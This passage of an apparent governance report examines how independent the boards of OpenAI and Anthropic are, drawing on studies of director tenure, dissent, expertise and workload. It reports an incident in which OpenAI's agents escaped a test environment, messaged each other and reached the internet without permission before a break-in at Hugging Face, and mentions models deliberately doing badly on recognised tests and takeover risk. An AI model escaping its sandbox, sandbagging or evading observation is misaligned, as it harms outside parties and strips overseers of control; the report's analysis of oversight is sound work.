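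Christiano has another link that a list of company boards would not show. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, but left the trust before joining the government in 2024. These roles help him compare OpenAI with other developers, but because of his recusal he can't use the government post to check what OpenAI tells him.

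### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

The interlock between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company is unusual because the Foundation is supposed to control the company. All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, so in practice those nine people decide whether to keep themselves in office.

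If the company's board approved a release and the Foundation later had to decide whether that was a serious mistake, nine of the eleven people deciding would be judging their own conduct. Only Kolter and Christiano would not have voted on the release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that the Foundation's power over appointments would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors became loyal mainly to the company.

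OpenAI's agreement with California reduces this danger for safety decisions. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when making them, so people who sit on both boards should apply the same standard on each. The danger is greater for decisions that affect safety but don't count as safety decisions. A financing deal that depends on rapid growth might be one, and Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as another example. On these decisions, the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests, while the Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the mission and the public.

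Shared directors also have an advantage, because they hear about the company's plans directly, while a fully separate board of part-time volunteers might learn only what management chose to report. It is probably better to have some shared directors and enough separate ones to outvote them when the Foundation reviews the company's conduct. OpenAI has far too few separate directors for that.

Christiano's appointment met the agreement's requirement for a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the 28 October 2026 deadline. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can follow its discussions without being a director.

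Christiano's arrival matters more on the Safety and Security Committee than on the full board. He and Kolter have two of the board's eleven votes, which can't decide anything if the shared directors vote together. On the committee, they hold two of five seats if the other members are the same as in 2024, so they need only one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman for a majority.

The agreement also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Training can teach a director to notice a conflict, but the same person must still resolve it. More useful evidence would be records showing that the Foundation's board met without company managers, took advice from its own lawyers, and reached a different conclusion from the company's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the Foundation has its own lawyers, and to describe cases where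 the two sets of duties conflicted and what the directors decided.

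## Checking tenure, reappointment and career incentives

A director's willingness to object can change with tenure, the time they have served on the board. New directors know little about the company and rely on managers to explain it, so they may miss a problem or doubt their own judgement. After several years they know which forecasts proved wrong and which managers play down bad news, but they have also worked closely with those managers and approved many of their plans, so they are more attached to both. Tenure also affects how soon someone will decide whether to reappoint the director, and a director who wants to stay may avoid annoying that person.

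### How company performance changes with tenure

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, looked for the point at which attachment starts to outweigh knowledge. They studied 2,222 listed American companies between 1998 and 2010 and calculated the average tenure of each board's outside directors, which was typically about eight years. They measured performance mainly by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's stock market value with the recorded value of its assets.

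Q rose with average tenure, levelled off between about 8 and 11 years, and then fell. The differences were modest, with Q roughly 2% lower on boards with average tenure below that range and 5% lower on boards above it. Profitability followed a similar curve, as did the quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions on the chief executive's pay.

Poor performance could cause long tenure, because a struggling company may find it hard to recruit new directors. Like Fracassi and Tate, Huang and Hilary used sudden deaths of directors, 151 in all, to address this. After allowing for the market, a company's shares fell by 1.4% over three days when a death moved average tenure away from the best-performing level, and rose by 1% when a death moved it closer. Investors may also have been reacting to other qualities of the director who died, but it is hard to see why those reactions would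 depend on whether average tenure moved toward or away from that level.

Long tenure did more damage where the chief executive was powerful, meaning a founder, someone with many years in the job, or someone who also chaired the board. Short tenure did more damage at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, which Huang and Hilary judged by how few stock analysts followed the company and how inaccurate their forecasts were. A founder-led AI lab is likely to fit both descriptions, so a very new board there is a concern as well as a very long-serving one.

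The labs' boards are still new. In December 2026 the eight outside directors of OpenAI's company had served for just under three years on average, or about two years excluding Adam D'Angelo. Anthropic has existed only since 2021, so none of its outside directors can have served for six years. If the American pattern holds at AI labs, inexperience is currently a bigger danger than attachment.

The best length of service may be shorter at a lab than at an ordinary company. Much of what a director learned in 2023 about how OpenAI tested its models would have been out of date by 2026, while a friendship formed that year could be as strong as ever. Nobody has tested this. Q also measures value to investors, which a justified delay might reduce.

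### What a tenure limit can do

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange set no limit on how long an independent director can serve. The UK's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on the board as a possible threat to independence, and a board that still considers such a director independent must explain why. Huang and Hilary note that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, also regards more than nine years as excessive. They report a 12-year limit in France and in a European Commission recommendation. Under 2021 guidelines for EU banks, supervisors presume that a director is no longer independent after 12 consecutive years unless the bank can show otherwise.

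Huang and Hilary's results don't justify either limit, because they are based on the average tenure of a whole board and the limits apply to individual directors. If directors joined at regular intervals and each left after nine years, the board's average tenure would be about four and a half years, or six with a 12-year limit. Both averages are below the range in which companies performed best. A board of four could also average ten years if two directors had served for 18 years and the others for two, and only the two longer-serving directors would break the limits.

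A strict nine-year limit could backfire at OpenAI. In 2027 it would remove D'Angelo, the only current director who took part in dismissing Sam Altman. An assessor should treat the ninth year as a reason to check what a director has challenged recently, and should not reclassify the director based on tenure alone.

### Why a director awaiting reappointment objects less

Chinese independent directors serve three-year terms and can serve only two in a row. Large shareholders or managers often nominate them, so directors have more reason to please those people in their first term than in their second, after which they have to leave.

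Jiang and colleagues used this difference to study career incentives by comparing directors who voted differently on the same proposal. On average, these directors dissented 34.1% of the time, but the rate is that high only because the comparison excludes proposals that nobody opposed.

The odds that a first-term director would dissent were about 0.8 times those of a second-term colleague. If the second-term director had a 34.1% chance of dissenting, the odds would be 0.52 (34.1 ÷ 65.9). Multiplying by 0.8 gives the first-term director odds of about 0.41, or a 29% chance. The table shows this effect beside the others.

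| Difference between two directors voting on the same proposal | Change from a 34% chance of dissent |
| --- | --- |
| In the first term, not the second | Falls to about 29% |
| Ten years older | Falls to about 31% |
| Mentioned more often in the press (by one standard deviation, a typical gap between directors) | Rises to about 38% |
| Holds more board seats (by one standard deviation) | Rises to about 37–38% |

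Second-term directors might dissent more because they know more about the company. Jiang and colleagues controlled for how long each director had served on boards in the same industry, and the first-term effect remained. But industry experience is only a rough measure of how well a director knows one company, so learning may still explain part of the gap. However, companies reappointed dissenters less often, so the second-term group had already lost some of the people most inclined to object. The pressure on first-term directors may therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

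The effect disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across boards, perhaps because managers bring fewer dubious proposals to directors who are ready to confront them.

Younger directors dissent more because they have more years in which to benefit from a good reputation. The effect was concentrated among directors who already had a reputation to protect. Being ten years older cut the chance of dissent from 46% to 23% among directors whom the national press had mentioned, but age made almost no difference among directors with no other board seat.

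Dissent also varied by profession. Lawyers' odds of dissenting were nearly twice those of a mixed group that included consultants, engineers and retired people, while heads of other companies were the least likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more alert to legal risk and that chief executives sympathise with management. Four of the eight outside directors of OpenAI's company (Bret Taylor, D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince) run businesses of their own. Their jobs are at most a mild warning sign, since D'Angelo was already running Quora when he helped to dismiss Altman.

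Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura (2018), cited by Ding and colleagues, found that American chief executives' jobs depended more closely on performance when directors were near re-election. The approaching decision made these directors stricter. This differs from the first-term effect, probably because shareholders vote on American directors, whereas insiders have more control over reappointment in China. In both countries, directors seem to pay more attention to whoever will decide their future. If so, letting shareholders decide would make a lab's directors less dependent on management, but it might also make them less willing to approve a costly delay.

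### What happened to the dissenters

Directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seats. Jiang and colleagues found that companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of other directors. Dissenters also left before their term ended more often (10.7% compared with 7.1%), though this difference in early departures was clear only among younger and less well-known directors.

Other companies seemed to reward directors who dissented. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more board seats elsewhere than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented. Again the effect came from directors who were not yet well known, perhaps because other companies learned more about them from a dissent.

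For a first-term director, the loss and the gain from dissent were similar in size. An 11-point lower chance of another three-year term means 0.33 fewer years of board service on average. If each new seat also lasts three years, 0.15 extra seats add 0.45 years. This rough estimate suggests that the reward from other companies was large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that dissent left directors better off, because it omits early departures, differences in pay and the unpleasantness of the dispute.

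Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* They studied the opinions that Chinese independent directors must publish on matters such as loan guarantees and deals with related parties. Only 138 of 10,142 opinions from 2005 to 2010 were critical. The 294 directors who criticised a decision held an average of 1.59 board seats in the year they did so and 1.02 two years later.

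Much of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since terms expire and directors retire. On the measure Du and colleagues used to compare the two groups, critics lost an average of 0.25 seats, compared with 0.14 for directors who had given clean opinions. Critics also gained fewer new seats, which directly conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' finding.

The studies may conflict because they used different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared each dissenter with colleagues on the same board, while Du and colleagues' main test of seat changes compared directors across companies. Companies that received critical opinions were losing money on average, which may have made it harder for any of their directors to get new seats. Jiang and colleagues also measured individual votes, while Du and colleagues measured opinions, which can combine the views of several directors. Du and colleagues'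 sample had more than two critics for every critical opinion, so other companies may have been unable to tell who had led the objection.

In both studies, critics were more likely to lose the seat they had objected from. Du and colleagues found this even when they looked only at companies that had received a critical opinion. An assessor can therefore treat the risk of losing the current seat as better established than the reward elsewhere, which is uncertain.

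### How penalties for other directors affect dissent

China's securities regulator can fine independent directors for negligence or ban them from the market. Ding and colleagues found an average fine of about $24,000, or two to three years of a director's fees. The damage to a career could be greater, because penalised directors later lost about half their independent directorships.

To test whether the threat of such penalties changes behaviour, Ding and colleagues studied directors who had sat on a board with someone the regulator later punished for events at another company. They excluded anyone directly connected to the punished company and compared the remaining directors with colleagues on their other boards who didn't know the punished person. Both groups served the same company in the same year, so a general tightening of regulation could not easily explain a difference between them.

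The groups dissented at similar rates before the penalty. Afterwards, directors who knew the punished person became about twice as likely to dissent, and the effect lasted at least five years. It was stronger when the fine was larger and when the two directors had similar professional backgrounds. Directors who had served on the same board as the punished person, but at a different time, did not become more likely to dissent. This makes it more likely that knowing the punished person caused the change.

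The change was small in absolute terms. In an average quarter, 0.28% of directors dissented at least once. An increase of about 0.4 percentage points, near the middle of the estimates, would raise that to roughly 0.7%.

Ding and colleagues could not tell whether the extra dissents were justified. A recorded dissent protects directors under Chinese law, so a frightened director may object to a sound proposal. Similarly, if a lab's directors faced penalties for approving a dangerous release but none for delaying a safe one, they would lean towards delay. That may be desirable when an accident could be catastrophic, but it would make a vote for delay weaker evidence of independent judgement.

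### Disapproval from other directors

A director may also fear being shunned on other boards for curbing a chief executive's power. Westphal and Khanna found that directors of low or middling status in business circles suffered most from being shunned. The practice also discouraged directors who had experienced it only indirectly, so it could deter many directors even if only a few were shunned.

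The business world they studied has since changed. Chu and Davis (2016) found that the tightly connected network of American boards broke up in the 2000s, when companies became less keen to recruit well-connected directors. A director whom one board shuns today may have little to fear from the rest. But the people who fund, staff and supply AI labs are a much smaller group, and a technology investor or founder may depend on their goodwill for most of a career. A retired general or a public health expert would have less to lose by upsetting them.

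### Why the Chinese findings may not carry over to AI labs

The first difference between Chinese companies and AI labs is whether they must publish directors' votes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to, so a future employer might never learn who had opposed a release, though the chief executive and the rest of the board would know. Secrecy would therefore remove much of the career reward for dissent, while dissenters would still face most of the penalties. A director could make the objection public by resigning, but would then lose the power to object again.

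Other companies may also value dissent over safety differently. Most Chinese dissenters were protecting investors, whereas a director who delays a profitable model may cost investors money. Some companies would admire that, as would governments, universities and charities, but the Chinese evidence on new board seats is little help in estimating how large the director's reward would be.

AI lab directors also differ from those in the Chinese sample, where 37% of independent directors were academics and only 14% were executives of other companies. Their fees averaged under $7,000 a year. Another board fee would hardly matter to a wealthy director such as Anthropic's Reed Hastings, and he is well known enough to find other work. In China, such directors faced no clear increase in the risk of early departure. But a seat at a leading AI lab offers influence that few other boards can match, so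 even a rich and famous director might be reluctant to lose it.

The first-term effect seems most likely to carry over, because it requires only that directors want to stay and that somebody can refuse to keep them. It could even last longer at a lab, since a Chinese director stops needing reappointment after three years, while a director without a term limit can hope for renewal indefinitely.

### Terms and renewal at OpenAI and Anthropic

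An assessor should first compare the date each director's term ends with the lab's planned release dates. Directors of Delaware companies normally face election every year, unless the board is divided into groups with longer, staggered terms. The lab's charter and bylaws should say which applies. A director who faces renewal a month after a major release is under more pressure than one with two years left.

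A director's reappointment date matters less if somebody can remove the director at any time, because the director is then in effect always awaiting reappointment. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board has that power. It shares most of its members with the company's board, so a director who opposed a release would depend mainly on colleagues involved in the same dispute to keep their seat. Altman has only one vote on the Foundation's board, but the other members may have sided with him.

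At Anthropic, Yasmin Razavi would need the support of the co-founders' company to be re-elected, while the other three outside directors depend on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the Chinese pattern holds, Razavi has the strongest reason of the four to avoid quarrelling with the chief executive, assuming Razavi wants to stay.

Trustees also face reappointment. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A trustee who wanted to replace a passive director would therefore need the other trustees' support for reelection within a year. This is safer than depending on management, but it could still discourage a trustee from being the only one to object. An assessor should check whether the trust agreement that Anthropic has since filed keeps these terms.

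A lab could reduce the pressure by giving directors a single term of perhaps six years, with removal only for misconduct. Like a Chinese director in a second term, they would then have no reappointment to seek. The lab would find it harder to remove a poor director and would regularly lose experienced ones, which could be a problem at a company that outsiders struggle to understand. Staggering the terms would at least stop the experienced directors from all leaving at once.

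The lab's history may show what happens to directors who oppose management. The assessor should list them and record whether each was reappointed and whether any later lost committee seats or access to information. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board soon after he returned. Those departures don't show what would happen to a director who only asked for another month of tests, but current directors may remember them when they consider opposing Altman.

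### Personal liability for neglecting safety

American directors rarely pay damages themselves. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Companies also usually buy insurance for their directors and promise to cover their legal costs. A director who approved a model's release after reading the risk report carelessly probably would not have to pay, but one who knowingly ignored warnings about the model could still face a claim.

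People harmed by a model would struggle to hold directors to the company's public purpose. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to give that purpose proper weight. For a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million of shares is enough. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and can take them to court. California's 2025 law on advanced AI lets the state fine companies, but not their directors, for breaking its safety rules.

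A lab's directors therefore have much less reason than Chinese directors to fear a personal penalty for approving something dangerous. The assessor should read the charter, the insurance policy and any agreement to cover directors' costs to see whether they would protect a director who ignored a written safety warning. The assessor should also ask the lab's lawyers whether voting against a release would reduce a director's legal risk. Delaware's corporation law expressly protects directors who record their dissent from an unlawful dividend, but it has no such rule for directors who dissent from the release of an unsafe product.

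## Checking expertise, information and time

Directors who can object without fear may still never do so. They may not understand a risk report well enough to see what is wrong with it. The report may omit the result that would have raised doubts, or it may be 300 pages long and arrive two days before the meeting. These failures all look like agreement in the minutes, so an assessor needs a way to tell them apart.

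### Understanding the evidence

Directors who know a company's industry seem to supervise it better. Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, identified which independent directors at large American companies had worked in the company's industry. Companies with such a director on the audit committee manipulated their reported profits less. Companies with more of these directors on the pay committee overpaid their chief executives less, and boards with more of them were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results.

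An experienced director knows what normal results look like and can tell when an explanation is weak. But experienced people can also choose which boards to join and may avoid companies with something to hide, so if their companies have fewer problems, the directors may not be the only reason.

Directors of an AI lab need more than experience of the software business. For example, a model may fail a test of its ability to build a weapon because it lacks the ability, or because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly. A director who has spent a career selling software will probably not think to ask which explanation is correct.

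Hospitals are a closer comparison to AI labs than most companies are, because their boards oversee both money and the safety of outsiders. For *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 American nonprofit hospitals. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities, and a minority of boards had received training in it. Boards of hospitals that scored well on standard measures of treatment were much more likely to have had this training and to discuss quality regularly.

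None of the chairs of the low-scoring hospitals said their hospital performed worse than the typical one, and 58% said it performed better. They had no obvious motive to protect bad care. They apparently did not know about it, although the scores were public.

The survey can't show that an attentive board improves care, since a well-run hospital may attract better directors. But it suggests a quick check for an AI lab. The assessor can ask directors how their lab's models compare with its competitors' before showing them an outside evaluator's results. If the directors are confident but wrong, the board has a problem that no independence test will detect.

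A harder test uses an old risk report, preferably from another lab so that nobody remembers the outcome. The assessor removes the conclusion and asks each director to mark the claims the decision depends on and say what result would have changed it. A lawyer or banker should notice if the whole case relies on one test, or if the people who built the model also chose the test, but needn't find a subtle flaw in the statistics.

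Not everyone on a safety committee has to be a specialist. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone used to lead the US military's Cyber Command. Adam D'Angelo is a technology executive, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer. Until September 2026, the committee therefore had strong knowledge of machine learning and computer security, but only Kolter could have judged most of the technical evidence about how models behave.

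Judging by their public careers, Anthropic's outside directors have less technical knowledge of AI safety. Vas Narasimhan may have the most useful experience, because he trained as a doctor and runs Novartis, which has to prove to regulators that its drugs are safe. He is probably used to asking who ran a trial and which results are missing. He would still need somebody to explain how a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, so an assessor should ask who advises Anthropic's safety and risk committee on this.

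### When experts favour risk

Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, as measured by both their accounts and movements in their share prices. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

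Minton and colleagues concluded that the experts had supported the extra risk, which looked good for shareholders at the time. They also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed, and found that this did not account for the pattern. Their conclusion fits the evidence that boards friendlier to shareholders did badly in the same crisis.

German banks seem to show the opposite. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks and found that banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more in the crisis. Boards at the publicly owned banks, where many members were politicians, had the weakest financial backgrounds.

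The two findings are compatible if expertise helps directors pursue an aim but doesn't determine what that aim is. An American expert could understand a complicated investment and judge it worth the risk for shareholders, while a German politician might approve a similar investment without realising it was risky. A lab's board could fail in either way.

Experts are most likely to share their profession's appetite for risk when the profession rewards risk-taking and others bear much of the loss. A banker who had prospered for 20 years by lending more would have learned that caution meant lower earnings. Engineers who have spent years training larger and larger models might likewise come to see a model's cheating on tests as a routine nuisance. Experts who still work in the field, or hope to return to it, also have to share its habits to keep their colleagues' respect.

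Directors chosen for their expertise can also bring their employer's interests to the board. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) found in *Financial Expertise of Directors* that companies borrowed more after a commercial banker joined the board. The extra money went mainly to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which suited the lenders better than the shareholders. At an AI lab, a cloud-computing executive might understand the technology well and still favour decisions that use the most computing capacity.

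The assessor should therefore record what kind of work each expert has been rewarded for. Building models commercially, researching their failures and working for a regulator all count as AI expertise, but they teach people to worry about different mistakes. If all the experts on a committee share a background, the committee might not question an assumption that their whole profession holds.

### Paul Christiano

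Paul Christiano's expertise is highly relevant to a safety committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models to give answers that people rate highly. He has also evaluated advanced models for the US government, including their abilities that affect national security.

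Christiano's government post needs checking, because published accounts differ on whether he still holds it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says that he "served" as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation says that he *is* an adviser at the Center and will sit on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. A TechCrunch article reposted by Ammon News also says that he will keep advising the government.

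The Foundation is the better authority on its own directors, so the assessor can accept its account of the director's board seats. The agency that employs him is the best authority on his government job, so the assessor should ask it whether he still holds the post, when it began or ended, and what the recusal covers. If he still does, the recusal limits the conflict of interest, but he would have to avoid carrying confidential information between the agency and the Foundation.

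Christiano's public statements are unusually good evidence of how he sees the risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that these figures were beliefs, not outputs of a precise model. His estimate had risen by November, when he considered the one-year risk closer to 10% than to 1% and pointed to AI's recent run of results in mathematics, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

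He also called on labs to halt work on better training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. In his view, an adversary could steal the improvements and race ahead just when the labs wanted to slow down for safety. He expected the security work to take months and admitted that few people shared his position.

Christiano's public call for a pause gives an assessor a rare chance to compare what a director says in public with what he does in private. He was speaking as a private citizen and did not say where anyone at OpenAI stood. The committee's records should show whether he has proposed the same pause at OpenAI, how management replied and whether he pressed the point. If he never raised it, his public candour would be weaker evidence of how he behaves as a director. He could have a good reason, such as a belief that one lab pausing alone would achieve little, but the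 assessor should ask him for it.

A director this worried about AI may ask for a delay regardless of the evidence about a particular model. The table uses invented rates to compare him with a less worried colleague.

| | Worried director | Relaxed director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks to delay a dangerous model | 90% of the time | 30% |
| Asks to delay a safe model | 50% | 3% |
| Odds that a request for delay favours "dangerous" | 1.8 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
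| Odds that an approval favours "safe" | 5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

The committee learns little about the model when the worried director asks for a delay, because he often asks for one. His approval is much more informative (0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5). For the relaxed director, a request for delay is much more informative than an approval. A committee benefits from having both directors if the other members know which is which.

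Christiano's expertise could also make his colleagues passive. If Seligman or D'Angelo assumes that he and Kolter would have spotted any technical problem, that member's vote adds little to the two specialists' votes. The assessor should check whether the other members ask questions of their own, and whether the committee ever hears from an outside specialist who disagrees with both Christiano and Kolter.

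His past employment at OpenAI could be useful, because former colleagues may tell him things that a formal report leaves out. He might be reluctant to criticize a training method he helped create. However, he warned in his statement on joining the board that rewarding AI agents in training could teach them to undermine human control.

Christiano also wrote that he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Many safety researchers have taken jobs at leading labs for similar reasons. This reasoning could lead a director to accept a bad decision to keep influence over the next one. The assessor might ask Christiano which decision would make him resign.

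If he holds no OpenAI shares, his expertise and his record of open criticism outweigh his old job. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading lab would leave very few people who could understand the evidence. He joined on 9 September, and Ammon News reports that OpenAI had released its Astra model the week before, so he deserves neither credit nor blame for that release.

### How much it costs a director to find out

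Even expert directors can't object to a result that nobody has told them about. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas showed how much this matters in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). Like Guo and Masulis, they used the American rules of the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors. They tested whether the effect on those companies' performance depended on how easily an outsider could learn about the business.

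They used stock analysts' work to judge how easily outsiders could understand a company. If many analysts follow a company, agree with one another and forecast its profits accurately, an outsider can evidently understand it easily. If few follow it, or their forecasts are often wrong, it is harder to understand. Performance improved when easily understood companies added outside directors, but adding them made performance worse at companies that were harder to understand.

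A director who knows little about a company may block good plans or approve bad ones, and may have replaced an insider who knew more. The result concerns profits and share values, so it is not direct evidence about safety.

Safety information at an AI lab is probably hard for directors to obtain, even by the standards of large companies. Management controls access to unreleased models, the tests are technical, and the results can go out of date within weeks. Many analysts will cover Anthropic once it goes public, but they will mostly forecast its revenue and will not be able to tell directors whether a model behaves differently when it is not being observed.

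The assessor can test whether information reaches directors by tracing a few past incidents. For each one, the lab should supply the dates when staff first noticed the problem, when a senior manager understood it, and when the board or its safety committee heard about it. The assessor should choose the incidents, including at least one that turned out to be harmless. If a lab tells directors only about problems that are already public, it gives them little information they couldn't get from the news.

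### What OpenAI's committee heard in summer 2026

The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, shows why the dates matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, seven to eight weeks after the internal team first noticed the agents' behaviour.

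OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages. A committee that relies on briefings from management can miss problems that management does not understand, so this committee may have heard nothing before 20 July even if management hid nothing.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new security controls, but both those briefings and the committee's oversight of the investigation came after the discovery. Neither the July announcement nor the August account gives the date the committee first learned that agents had been getting around their restrictions.

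That date would help identify what went wrong. If OpenAI told the committee in May or June and the members saw no cause for concern, they lacked expertise or the willingness to act. If the news was in a long report that none of them had finished reading, they lacked time. If they heard only in late July, the problem was how information reached them, and replacing the members would not have helped.

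OpenAI has since changed how staff report problems. The August account promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, but it does not specify when directors must be told. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. An assessor should ask OpenAI for the three dates for each of those six incidents, which would be a good first test of the new process.

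OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, could make the committee's work easier. It proposes that the company have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI presents its proposals as early guidelines and says it is still working on a framework. But even a director with no technical training could ask whether the documentation existed on the day a run restarted, and who had signed it.

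### Staff and sources of its own

From the start, the SSC has depended on the people it oversees for much of its information. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), when it made the SSC an independent oversight committee, that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter may also attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information the board receives about safety decisions.

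The right to receive papers is much less useful without staff to read them and check them against the underlying results. The company must give the Foundation the resources and staff it reasonably needs. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

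The committee may have support that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the assessor should ask for names, job titles and budgets. It matters just as much who can dismiss these people. An analyst whom the committee hires and pays can be blunter than one on loan from the company's safety department, who will eventually return to a manager whose work they have been checking.

If each of the committee's five members can give it 150 hours a year, they supply 750 hours in all. A full-time analyst works about 1,800 hours a year, so a staff of three would give the committee about seven times as many hours as its members do. The staff could use that time to rerun a few tests or read the raw logs.

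The company's own safety staff remain important, because they see most problems first. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a team assessing catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that it still existed. A reorganisation might do no harm, but the committee should know who now writes the assessments it reads and whether those people have lost any independence from the product teams.

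Staff can also contact directors directly. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to an alleged "breach of trust", according to CBS News.

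An assessor doesn't need to decide who was right, because directors will hear less if staff believe that speaking up is dangerous, even if that belief is mistaken. The assessor should find out whether employees can reach the committee without a manager's permission, as risk officers at many banks can reach their boards, and how many did so in the past year. If no one did at a company with thousands of employees, that would be a bad sign. The SSC's response to the letter is also worth requesting, since it would show what members do with information that management did not choose for them.

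Directors can also get information from outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation of how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. A committee that can commission such work itself, and receive the results before management edits them, has an inexpensive way to check what management tells it.

### Finding the time

Directors with many board seats may have too little time for any of them. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani studied 508 of the largest American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their assets. Their chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after poor results.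 On this last measure, independent boards that were busy did no better than boards dominated by insiders.

Share prices rose when a busy director left a board. When a director became busy by taking another seat, share prices fell at the companies where the director already served. These reactions make it less likely that weak companies simply attract busy directors, although investors can misjudge a director's value.

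Later researchers disagreed about how far the finding applies. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013) that busy boards were common and added value at companies that had recently gone public, probably because their members had useful contacts and experience. The benefit was smallest at the largest, most established companies, which need supervision more than advice.

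Other studies support the original concern. In *Distracted Directors*, Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014) studied the deaths of directors and chief executives, which suddenly increase the remaining directors' committee work. Share prices fell at the other companies where those remaining directors served. Roie Hauser (2018) studied the reverse case in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*. When a merger abolished a board, its directors had more time for their other companies, and those companies became more profitable.

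For safety decisions, the warning about busy boards is a better guide than the study of young companies, even though Anthropic has only just gone public. A director reviewing a dangerous model is supervising management, and needs time to read the evidence even if they have good contacts.

A count of board seats leaves out the most demanding job many of these directors have. Narasimhan runs Novartis, and four of the eight outside directors of OpenAI's company run businesses. Christiano and Kolter also have other work. European Union law limits directors of large banks to four non-executive seats, or two if they also have an executive post.

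A more direct test is to compare the time the reading takes with the time directors have. Suppose the papers for a release run to 300 pages and a careful reader manages 15 pages an hour, so reading them all takes 20 hours. If the papers arrive on Thursday for a meeting on Monday, a director with a full-time job might find eight hours and read 40% of them. The assessor can get the page counts and delivery dates from the company secretary, and ask directors how many free hours their diaries show. A short summary would save time, but its author would decide which doubts the directors see.

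A director's average workload over a year can also hide the weeks that matter most. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026 and restarted its largest training run two days later. It released Astra in early September, disclosed six more incidents on the 16th and held back the next version on the 28th. A director who could spare 12 hours a month would have had about 13 hours to deal with all of these events.

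## Interviewing directors and observing meetings, as bank supervisors do

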